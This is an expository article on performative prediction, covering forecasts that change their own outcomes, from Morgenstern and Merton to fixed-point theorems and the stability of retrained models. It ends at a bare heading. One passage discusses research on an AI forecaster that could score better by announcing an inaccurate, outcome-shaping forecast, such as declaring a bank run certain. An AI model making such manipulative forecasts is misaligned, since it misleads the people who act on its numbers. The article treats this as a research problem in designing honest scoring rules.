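# Performative prediction: forecasting people whose behavior the forecast changes

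## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction is forecasting in which the forecast influences the outcome it predicts. It is common in forecasts of human behavior, because the people concerned can hear the forecast or be affected by decisions based on it. Economists, sociologists and philosophers discussed it under other names for most of the twentieth century. Since 2020 it has also been a research area within machine learning, the branch of computing that fits predictive rules to data.

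In the standard example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The larger payments strain the borrower's budget and make default more likely than it was before the estimate. The example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the field within machine learning when its first version appeared in 2020. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening after a concert, when an accident has partly blocked the main road and a small country road looks faster to everyone leaving at once.

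A prediction is self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance of the predicted outcome, and self-defeating if making it lowers that chance. The definitions refer to chance because requiring a guarantee would exclude nearly every forecast in social science, including obvious cases. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each decide by coin toss. An analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. The announcement raises Jones's chance of winning from under 0.1% to over 99.9%, but it doesn't guarantee the win, since all ten coins could still land for Smith.

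A self-fulfilling forecast can still be inaccurate. Suppose that applicants of a certain kind default 10% of the time at the ordinary interest rate. The bank predicts 10%, considers that high, and raises their interest rate, and 15% of them then default. Predicting a high risk led to more defaults, but the predicted figure was still too low. Forecasters call a prediction calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and the bank's model would have been calibrated only if the bank had not acted on it.

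In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew a related distinction between private and public predictions. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that a private prediction has no causal power, while a public one can alter the course of events. A forecast in a sealed envelope is private, but a forecast can be public in this sense even if the people it describes never see it. For example, if a bank uses a hidden credit score to set interest rates, the score affects borrowers because they react to the rates. A public forecaster has to know how events would go without the forecast, as a private forecaster does, and also how the forecast will change them.

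### How a forecast reaches its outcome

Sometimes people hear a forecast of their own behavior and respond to it, as the drivers do. They may also respond to the existence of a predictive model without hearing any forecast about themselves. Borrowers who learn what a bank's model rewards can change their payment patterns to suit it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after discovering that a model that predicts students' success uses the number of books at home.

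In other cases, somebody else acts on the forecast. Some US school districts predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low chances, hoping to prove the low forecasts wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital models whose forecasts have opposite effects. One estimates the likelihood that a patient will return soon after discharge. A high estimate prompts follow-up care, and the patient stays well at home. The other estimates the likelihood of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The prediction then appears correct in the hospital's records, and nobody finds out whether continued treatment would have saved the patient.

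The forecaster can also be the one who acts on the forecast, which gives it some control over whether the forecast comes true. The bank both estimates the risk and sets the rate. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it.

These routes can operate together, and they call for different remedies. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank might deal with the effect of its own interest rates by predicting default separately for each rate it could charge. This is feasible in principle because the bank knows which rate it will choose, but it would need evidence about similar borrowers at different rates. Applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score are a harder problem, because the correlations in the bank's old records may no longer hold for them.

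### Morgenstern, Merton and Buck

The worry that forecasts can make themselves false is nearly a century old. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, published *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"). He concluded that the tools of economic theory and statistics made economic forecasting impossible in principle. According to Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, he gave three reasons. Economic data came in samples too small and too mixed for statistical inference, the mechanisms underlying prices lacked the regularity that prediction needs, and a published forecast would create expectations among consumers, whose reactions would make it false.

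Only the last of these reasons concerns performativity, and better data would not remove it. Morgenstern illustrated it with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do. Moriarty can work out what Holmes expects and do something else, but Holmes can work that out too. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern called this an "insoluble paradox" and thought that adding more people made it worse.

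The next few years seemed to bear Morgenstern out, but they are poor evidence that a forecast defeated itself. Antholz (2006), in *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, a history of how Germans have checked their economic forecasts, notes that in February 1928 a Berlin research institute suggested the business cycle might run more calmly over the next few years. The Wall Street crash came in 1929. The forecast would have defeated itself only if the announcement of calm had helped to bring on the slump. This looks more like an ordinary failure of the kind that Morgenstern's points about data and mechanisms already cover.

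Morgenstern also drew too strong a conclusion from the argument from reactions. A forecaster who ignores reactions is liable to miss, but not every forecast must miss, because the forecaster might allow for the reaction in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, gave a mathematical version of that reply in 1954, using what are now called fixed-point theorems. Holmes and Moriarty are also a special case, because Moriarty wants to prove Holmes wrong, whereas drivers leaving a concert just want to get home.

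Reactions to a forecast can also help make it come true. The sociologist Robert Merton made this case famous, and the Oxford handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) credits him with coining the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Merton told a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. One Wednesday a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors line up to withdraw their money, the lines alarm other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton drew nearly the same contrast as Morgenstern, noting that predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. He mentioned self-defeating forecasts, which he called "suicidal" prophecies, only in a footnote and set them aside.

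Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. In machine learning, the prophecy doesn't have to start out false. The loan applicant may well have been riskier than average before the bank raised the rate. This makes the forecaster's mistake harder to find, because the recorded defaults reflect both the risk that was already there and the risk the bank added.

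Merton's main subject was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many of those workers took the work that employers offered them during strikes, which seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. Merton called the result a "reign of error" because whoever makes such a prediction can cite the actual course of events as proof. As evidence that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, he noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. Further observation of the workers who remained excluded would have been weaker evidence.

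Kopec calculates how much a correct forecast can mislead the forecaster when announcing it affects the outcome. If the announcement guarantees that the prediction comes true, its success is no evidence for the theory behind it, because the prediction would have come true even if the theory were wrong. Weaker effects can still distort the evidence. Suppose three voters each toss a fair coin to choose between candidates X and Y, and an analyst hypothesizes that voter A will choose X. X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a victory for X favors the hypothesis by three to one. Suppose instead that the analyst announces that X will win, and this persuades voter B to vote for X. X is then certain to win if A votes for X and has a 1/2 chance if A does not, so a victory for X favors the hypothesis by only two to one. In Kopec's other versions of the example,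 the ratio rises to four or falls to 3/4. When the ratio is below one, a successful prediction counts against the hypothesis that produced it.

In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck tried to say exactly which predictions belong to this family, which he called reflexive. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes his example. An agricultural economist foresees a surplus of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, so many of them that the surplus never arrives and the price perhaps even rises. On Buck's account a prediction is reflexive if it meets four conditions:

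1. Its truth or falsity would have been different if its publication status (published or unpublished) had been different.
2. The status it actually had was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that influenced what happened.
3. Those people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about its publication or the consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected by the predictor or by those discussing the case.

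The contrast between normal and abnormal conditions, which Grünbaum considered sound in his *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), fits the machine learning cases badly. A bank that prices loans by risk score does so every working day, under normal conditions. The requirement of belief fits just as badly if it applies to the borrowers, since the score affects even those who have never heard of it.

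Harel would keep the belief requirement. In one of his counterexamples to a looser definition, a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors report on the prediction because they expect it to interest readers, without believing or disbelieving it, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. Harel denies that anyone has reacted to the prediction in the sense that matters to him. The total changed either way, so the distinction does not affect the forecast's accuracy, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how people respond. A grower who reasons about next year's price and a borrower who runs out of money are responding to different things.

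Buck's opening condition carries over to all the later work. It depends on what would have happened if the forecaster had not published the forecast, and for any single forecast nobody can observe the outcome both with and without publication.

### Models, loss and retraining

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. Philosophers call a sentence like "I apologize" a performative utterance because saying it performs the act of apologizing. Perdomo and colleagues applied the word to predictive models.

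A model here is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. A lender's model might take an applicant's income and payment history and return a probability of default. The rule contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on past cases, where the loss is a penalty for the error in each prediction. With squared loss, a common choice, a predicted default probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults.

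Ordinary machine learning assumes that future cases will resemble past ones no matter which model the forecaster deploys. Performativity breaks this assumption. Morgenstern worried about a central forecast that moves a whole economy, whereas Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in machine learning the individual predictions cause the change. Each one may affect a single borrower or viewer, and together they change the population that the model has to predict.

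Engineers notice that the data have shifted and the model has become less accurate, and they usually respond by retraining it on newer records. Perdomo and colleagues write that this process is commonly seen as a regrettable "cat and mouse game". Retraining is sensible if the change came from outside, as when a hospital's patients grow older on average. But if the model itself caused the change, deploying the new version changes the data again. Whether the need to retrain ever ends depends on the distribution map, the rule that gives the data each possible model would produce.

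Retraining can also introduce errors. Suppose the hospital's follow-up care works, and patients with high readmission scores stop coming back. A model fitted to the new records without data on who received the extra care would rate those patients as low risk, and the hospital might then stop the care that kept them well. Lenders have a different gap in their records. Fybish and Susnjak observe that lending decisions can leave a bank with data only on the loans it approved, so it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

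### What a planner would need to know

A bank choosing an interest rate needs to know how the borrower would respond to each rate it might set. A school deciding whom to help needs to know what each student would do with and without help. Anyone who changes other people's circumstances to achieve a goal needs this kind of information, and records of how people behaved under the old circumstances provide only part of it.

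Molinism, a theological doctrine named after the sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina, holds that God knows what every possible free creature would do in any circumstances, and knows it before deciding which creatures and circumstances to create. Philosophers call this middle knowledge. "Before" refers to the order of explanation rather than time, since God's decision draws on this knowledge but does not determine it. A machine forecaster usually learns in the reverse order. It deploys a model, records what people do, and adjusts, so much of its information about their responses depends on its own earlier actions. How much middle knowledge could such a forecaster acquire, and what happens to people when it steers them with only part of that knowledge?

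## When a published forecast can still come true

A forecaster who expects people to react can try to publish a number that will be right once they have reacted. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when such a number exists for market prices. Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, where voters may switch to the candidate whom a forecast puts ahead (a bandwagon effect) or behind (an underdog effect). Both answers require that a small change in the published forecast produce only a small change in the outcome.

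Suppose a candidate would win 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast lowers her share by half a point for every point it puts her above 50%. If a pollster publishes 54%, she wins 52%. If the pollster publishes 52%, she wins 53%. But if the pollster publishes 52⅔%, she wins 52⅔%, so the forecast is correct even though publishing it changed her share of the vote.

### The 1954 theorem

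Let y be the announced forecast and let the response function R(y) be the resulting outcome, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast is correct after publication if R(y) = y, which makes it a fixed point of R. The theorem is that if R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, then it has at least one fixed point.

The proof uses the gap between outcome and forecast, g(y) = R(y) − y. At the endpoints, g(0) = R(0) cannot be negative and g(1) = R(1) − 1 cannot be positive. If g is zero at either endpoint, that endpoint is a fixed point. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it equals zero somewhere in between, and there R(y) = y.

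Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square that has forecasts along the bottom, outcomes up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Nobody can draw a line from the square's left edge to its right edge without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as a list of prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the intermediate value theorem.

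The proof holds regardless of why people react or whether they push the outcome toward the forecast or away from it. The theorem therefore refutes Morgenstern for any continuous response, but it doesn't give the forecaster the correct number. The pollster could have learned the 54% figure from a good private survey, but also had to know the strength of the underdog effect to arrive at 52⅔%. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers proved that correct forecasts exist without addressing how to find them efficiently.

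The condition can also fail where one might expect it to hold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied the question in a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it drew on a very narrow class of data. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in those economies, because the theorem guarantees a fixed point whenever they all hold.

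### A bank run with three correct forecasts

The theorem promises at least one correct forecast, and there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

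R(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper can correctly announce 10%, 60% or 90%. Between 10% and 60%, the actual risk is lower than the announced risk. For example, if the newspaper announces 50%, the risk is 47.6%. Between 60% and 90%, the actual risk is higher, and announcing 70% produces a risk of 71.8%.

Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the last one produced. Starting from 50%, it publishes 47.6%, then 44.6%, then 41.0%, and continues down toward 10%. Starting from 70%, it publishes 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and continues up toward 90%. An announcement of exactly 60% would be correct, but every starting point below 60% leads to 10%, and every one above it leads to 90%. The slope of R explains this. Close to 10%, each round leaves only about 40% of the remaining distance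 to 10%, and close to 90%, it leaves about 64% of the distance to 90%. Close to 60%, each round increases the distance from 60% by about 22%.

So the bank's prospects depend on the newspaper's first guess. Two equally skilled newspapers with the same readers could start at 59% and 61% and both end up with accurate forecasts, the first for a safe bank and the second for a doomed one. The procedure also assumes that the newspaper can estimate the risk its current announcement produces. Whether a single bank fails is very little evidence of that risk, so the newspaper would need something like repeated surveys of depositors.

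The newspaper needs a reason other than accuracy to choose between the 10% and 90% forecasts. With squared error, the expected penalty for a correct forecast of probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90% and 0.24 at 60%. The two extreme forecasts score better than the 60% forecast because they leave less uncertainty, but they score the same as each other, even though the depositors would not consider them equally good.

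A forecaster who only wanted the best score wouldn't announce any of the three. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the actual risk rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. This forecast is less accurate than the correct forecast of 90%, but it scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards forecasters for reporting their honest beliefs when forecasts do not affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, some response functions have a single fixed point that scores worse than another forecast. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced.

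Changing the scoring rule solves only part of the problem. When there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on how steeply their probabilities respond to the forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But the rule's rewards are very uneven. A small mistake near a probability of two-thirds might cost millions of dollars, and the same mistake near one-half a few cents. No scoring rule can do this with three or more outcomes. The newspaper that kept correcting itself avoided the problem by taking the current risk as given at each step and reporting it.

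### A person who does the opposite

Continuity is plausible for a large electorate, where a slightly higher forecast changes a few minds. It is less plausible for one person. Suppose an analyst tells Anna how she will vote in tomorrow's referendum, and she is determined to do the opposite. Announcing a probability doesn't help if Anna votes no whenever the stated chance of a yes is above 50% and votes yes otherwise. The graph of her response then jumps from 1 to 0 where it would have crossed the diagonal, so no forecast is correct. Even a contrarian can be forecast correctly if her response is continuous. For example, if she votes yes with probability 1 − y when the analyst announces y, 50% is the one correct forecast.

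Philosophers call the extreme case the paradox of predictability. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reconstruct it from four premises:

1. The universe is deterministic, so its state at one time and the laws of nature together fix its state at every later time.
2. A predictor inside the universe, with unlimited information and computing power, must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time. This prediction, P, succeeds if it equals the person's later choice, A.
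3. The person finds out P before choosing.
4. Anyone who finds out P does the opposite, so A = not-P.

Success would require P = not-P, which no answer satisfies, and more information or faster computers would not change that.

The fourth premise doesn't require free will, or even a person. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other one. Anyone could build such a box, and Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that determinism by itself doesn't prevent this. Dorst points out that the case is not strictly paradoxical, since it shows only that a perfect predictor, a working box and the delivery of the prediction to the box cannot all occur together. He compares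 it with Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If there were such a program, somebody could write another that consulted it and then did the opposite of what it predicted. According to Dorst, Gijsbers (2021) thinks this resemblance is part of the solution to the paradox, while Garrett and Joaquin (2021) think a logical impossibility needs no further explanation.

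Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor writes 0 whenever it cannot find an answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the person will choose 1, but the predictor cannot put that answer on the slip the person will read. It could write 1 on a second slip, seal it in an envelope and be right. This is an extreme case of Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between private and public prediction, and the same limit would apply to a prophet who told Anna what God foresaw.

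Rummens and Cuypers think the difficulty arises because the predictor is part of the universe it predicts. An observer outside the universe could foresee both the failed prediction and the choice, because nobody inside could react to that observer's forecast. But the sealed envelope is inside the universe too. What matters in practice is whether the prediction influences the choice, and they allow that people can predict Jupiter's orbit because their calculations have no appreciable effect on the planet. They also think that when a choice depends on a prediction of it, there is generally no correct prediction. That seems too pessimistic. Someone choosing between 0 and 1 can respond to an announcement of 0 or 1 in four ways: match it, reverse it, choose 0 regardless or choose 1 regardless. The predictor can make a correct announcement in every case except reversal.

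Michael Scriven's version of the argument, from the mid-1960s, was meant to work even if the forecast was never announced. He imagined a person who has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation, and then does the opposite of the result. Scriven concluded that human behavior contains an essential unpredictability. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) explain why the predictor can't solve the problem by reversing its answer. However many times it does so, the person repeats the whole calculation, including the reversals, and defies the final answer.

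Lewis and Richardson's own objection concerns the amount of calculation. The predictor has to work out what the person will do, including the person's calculations, and the person has to repeat the predictor's calculations. For any given person there could be a predictor with enough computing power to finish, and for any given predictor there could be a person with enough to repeat its work. It doesn't follow that any pair could both finish against each other, as Scriven's argument requires, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that one could. Allowing the person unlimited time doesn't rescue the argument, because if the predictor also has unlimited time, neither may ever stop.

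This objection doesn't apply to Anna, because the analyst tells her the answer and she doesn't have to calculate it. Rummens and Cuypers also require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a set time, so that it can't succeed by waiting until the person has no time left to react. The argument is therefore sound for announced predictions but unproven for secret ones. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, likewise denies that the paradox shows that a deterministic universe is unpredictable.

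Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, drew a bolder conclusion in a series of papers beginning in 1960. He held that a person's choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, even in a deterministic universe. As Rummens and Cuypers describe his view, a prediction counts as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard or believed it. This is a good test for a forecast intended for publication, but it's a poor definition of truth, because the slip in the sealed envelope would not be true even though the person does exactly what it says.

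Being unpredictable doesn't make anyone free either, since the box with two lights also makes predictions about it false. Rummens and Cuypers give a contrasting example of a man who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbor fix a shed, sees no good reason not to, and helps. The prediction was public and correct, and hearing it did not make him less free.

### Forecasts drawn at random

Sudden responses also arise without defiance. Schools that use graduation forecasts to decide whom to help often apply a fixed cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a student near the cutoff gets help. Earlier results in performative prediction mostly excluded such cases by assuming that responses change smoothly with the forecast. Perdomo drops the assumption and shows that a forecaster can still be accurate on average by choosing some forecasts at random.

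Suppose a large number of voters all respond as Anna does, and each receives a forecast of their own vote. The analyst tells 50.5% of them that their chance of voting yes is 50%, and tells the rest that it is 51%. The first group votes yes and the second votes no, so the average forecast and the share of yes votes are both 50.5%. Giving everyone the same forecast could not produce this match, because they would all vote the same way.

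Matching averages is a weak standard, however. The analyst could tell half the voters that they will certainly vote yes and the other half that they will certainly vote no. Every forecast would be wrong, and yet the average forecast and the share of yes votes would both be 50%. Perdomo therefore uses a stricter standard called performative multicalibration. Let x stand for the facts about a person, p for the forecast that the person receives, and y for the outcome. The forecaster must satisfy a collection of tests, each of which is a function c(x, p) that gives every case a weight. The forecaster is performatively multicalibrated, to within a tolerance ε, if every test in the collection satisfies

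|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε.

E stands for the average over people, the forecaster's random choices, and the outcomes that the forecasts bring about. A test that gives everyone a weight of 1 compares the average forecast with the average outcome, and Perdomo identifies it with the guarantee sought in 1954. A test that gives a weight of 1 to borrowers under thirty and 0 to everyone else checks the forecasts for young borrowers. Weights can also depend on the forecast. If each case's weight equals its forecast, the analyst who was wrong about everybody fails the test with an average error of one-half.

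The analyst who mixes 50% and 51% does much better on that test, and on any other whose weights change continuously with the forecast. The 50% forecasts are 50 percentage points too low, and the 51% forecasts are too high by about the same amount. Such a test gives nearly equal weights to nearly equal forecasts, so the errors almost cancel. The analyst can make the remaining error as small as desired by moving the two forecasts closer together.

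However, no forecasts for these voters can pass every test with a sharp cutoff. Among voters who hear a number above 50%, nobody votes yes, so those forecasts are too high by more than half. Among the others, everybody votes yes, so those forecasts are too low by at least half. At least one of the two groups contains half of the voters or more, so a test that singles out that group finds an error of at least a quarter, averaged over all voters. Randomizing the forecasts doesn't avoid this if the voters see the number they are assigned. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that passes tests with sharp cutoffs by drawing forecasts at random, but it could not succeed against these voters, because they respond to the number drawn. Perdomo's result therefore answers Morgenstern only if one is willing to treat 50% and 51% as nearly the same forecast.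 It also doesn't make the forecasts useful, since numbers that are all close to 50% don't help predict who will vote which way.

### How the forecaster finds them

Unlike the analyst in the example, who knew exactly where the voters' responses jumped, Perdomo's forecaster has to learn from experience, making one forecast at a time and observing each outcome. One suitable method is K29, an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each new person, it uses its past errors to score the possible forecasts from 0 to 1, giving more weight to earlier cases in which the person and the forecast were similar, according to the tests, to the current person and the forecast being scored. A positive score means forecasts like this one have tended to be too low, and a negative score means they have tended to be too high. The algorithm forecasts 1 if the score at 1 is positive or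 zero, and 0 if the score at 0 is negative or zero. Otherwise the score goes from positive to negative somewhere between 0 and 1, and the algorithm searches for a forecast at which it is zero.

That last step uses the intermediate value theorem again, but the continuous function now describes the forecaster's record of errors instead of how people respond, as it did in 1954. The record of errors is continuous because the tests are continuous, so people's responses don't have to be.

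Choosing forecasts this way prevents each new error from adding to the errors already built up in the same direction, whatever the outcome. After T forecasts, the total error on any of the tests is at most proportional to the square root of T, so the average error shrinks toward zero. This guarantee holds even if an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the most damaging outcome, so it also holds when people react to the forecasts.

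Perdomo then converts this running procedure into a finished forecasting rule. This step is called an online-to-batch conversion. The algorithm revises its rule after every outcome, so after n people it has used n rules. For each new person, the finished forecaster picks one of these n rules at random and applies it without revising it further. Because each outcome depends only on the facts about that person and the forecast they receive, the finished forecaster's expected error on any test is the average of the n rules' expected errors. The errors recorded during learning deviate from those expected errors only by chance, and a standard inequality for sequences of such deviations limits their total.

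For a finite collection of tests with weights between −1 and 1, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is the best possible rate for estimating the bias of a coin, so performativity hardly slows learning. Learning still takes a lot of data, though. With 100 tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.21 after ten thousand people and about 0.02 after a million. Even a bound of 0.02 does not limit the error for a group that makes up 1% of the population, because the average error across everyone could be that small however large the error within the group. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors may be much smaller.

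The conversion also relies on assumptions that some of the earlier examples violate. The facts about each person must not change in response to the forecasting rule, which excludes the family that buys books to improve a child's predicted success. Each person's outcome may depend on their own forecast but not on anyone else's, which excludes drivers whose journeys depend on where a navigation service has sent other cars. And people must keep responding to forecasts as they did while the algorithm was learning.

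If the assumptions hold, the forecaster can be accurate in Perdomo's sense with very little information about the people it forecasts. It records the forecast each person received and what that person then did, but it doesn't have to estimate what the same person would have done after a different forecast.

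## Stable and optimal models

Perdomo's method of drawing forecasts at random needs the facts about each person to stay the same. Loan applicants break that condition when they rearrange their finances to suit a bank's model, because this changes the records the model uses. The framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 covers models that change the facts about people, their outcomes, or both. It treats all of these as changes in the data the forecaster will see.

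Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map D(θ) gives the population data, both facts and outcomes, that would result from deploying that model. It plays the same role as the 1954 response function, but its input is a whole model instead of one announced number. In the basic version, the data don't depend on which models were deployed earlier, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. The forecaster usually doesn't know the map and sees data only from the models it has deployed.

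Write ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a single case z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula because they affect both the predictions and the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that the stable model itself produces, so a forecaster who retrains on those data gets the same model back.

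Stability is easier to check than optimality. The forecaster collects current records, trains a new model on them, and sees whether it predicts them better than the old one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because nothing in its data contradicts it. To check optimality, the forecaster would have to compare the model with rivals on the data that each rival would have produced, which it has never seen.

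### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the actual probability is

½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the effect of X on the coin, and ε is how much the coin follows the forecast. Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.1.

Before the forecaster deploys a model, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when X = 1, so the forecaster chooses θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the figure to 72%. Retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.22, and the next round gives 0.222, because each round replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.1θ. With further rounds, θ approaches its value in the stable model, μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.2222.

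The optimal model differs from the stable one. With squared loss, the performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance of heads | Performative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

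The stable model forecasts the coin's probability exactly, while the optimal model exaggerates it by 2.5 percentage points. The optimal model still has the lower risk. Expected squared loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, plus the variance of the flip, which is greatest for a fair coin. Exaggerating adds about 0.0006 to the squared gap but reduces the variance by about 0.0012, because it pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty. The newspaper that announced that a bank run was certain improved its score in the same way.

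If a higher forecast instead makes heads less likely, the optimal model understates the probability of heads. With ε = −0.1, it predicts 66.7% when the true figure is 68.3%, because a higher forecast would bring the coin closer to fifty-fifty. In this example, the stable and optimal models are the same only if the forecast has no effect.

### The retraining theorem

Retraining settles down in the coin example because the coin moves only a tenth as far as the forecast does. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this, using three constants:

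- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance r apart, their data are at most εr apart. The distance between two populations here is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the cases in one population to turn it into the other.
- The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss depends on the data. The slope, or gradient, is what training uses to decide which way to adjust the parameters. Shifting a case by a distance r changes the gradient for that case by at most βr.
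- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward. At a distance r from the best parameters, the average gradient is at least γr.

By the theorem, if ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ equals ε, and each round leaves a tenth of the distance. If εβ/γ were 0.5, less than a thousandth of the distance would remain after ten rounds. If it were 0.99, halving the distance could take up to 69 rounds.

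To prove this, take any two models θ and φ, and let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that result from retraining on D(θ) and D(φ). We want to show that G(θ) and G(φ) are closer together than θ and φ.

Consider the average gradient at G(φ). On the data D(φ) it is zero, because G(φ) has the lowest loss there. On the data D(θ) the lowest loss is at G(θ), so by strong convexity the gradient at G(φ) must be at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖, where the double bars denote distance. But the two sets of data are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, so by smoothness, replacing one with the other can change the gradient by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. Since the gradient was zero on D(φ), it can't be larger than that on D(θ). Putting the two bounds together gives

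γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. (If the best parameters lie at the edge of the permitted range, the gradient there may not be zero, but the final inequality still holds.)

When the ratio is below one, the steps between successive models shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem the sequence converges to a model that retraining leaves unchanged. There can't be two such models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

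The 1954 theorem showed that a correct forecast exists but gave no method for finding it. This one gives a method but needs a stronger assumption. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model exists for any finite sensitivity ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters are bounded. The sensitivity has to be small only to guarantee that retraining will find that model.

The proof assumes that the forecaster sees all of D(θ) and minimizes the loss exactly, but neither assumption is essential. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work in which the forecaster makes one small adjustment after each new case and still converges whenever ε is below γ/β. The forecaster can deploy each adjustment immediately or make many adjustments before deploying a new version. Waiting reduces the number of deployments but requires more data.

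### What goes wrong without the assumptions

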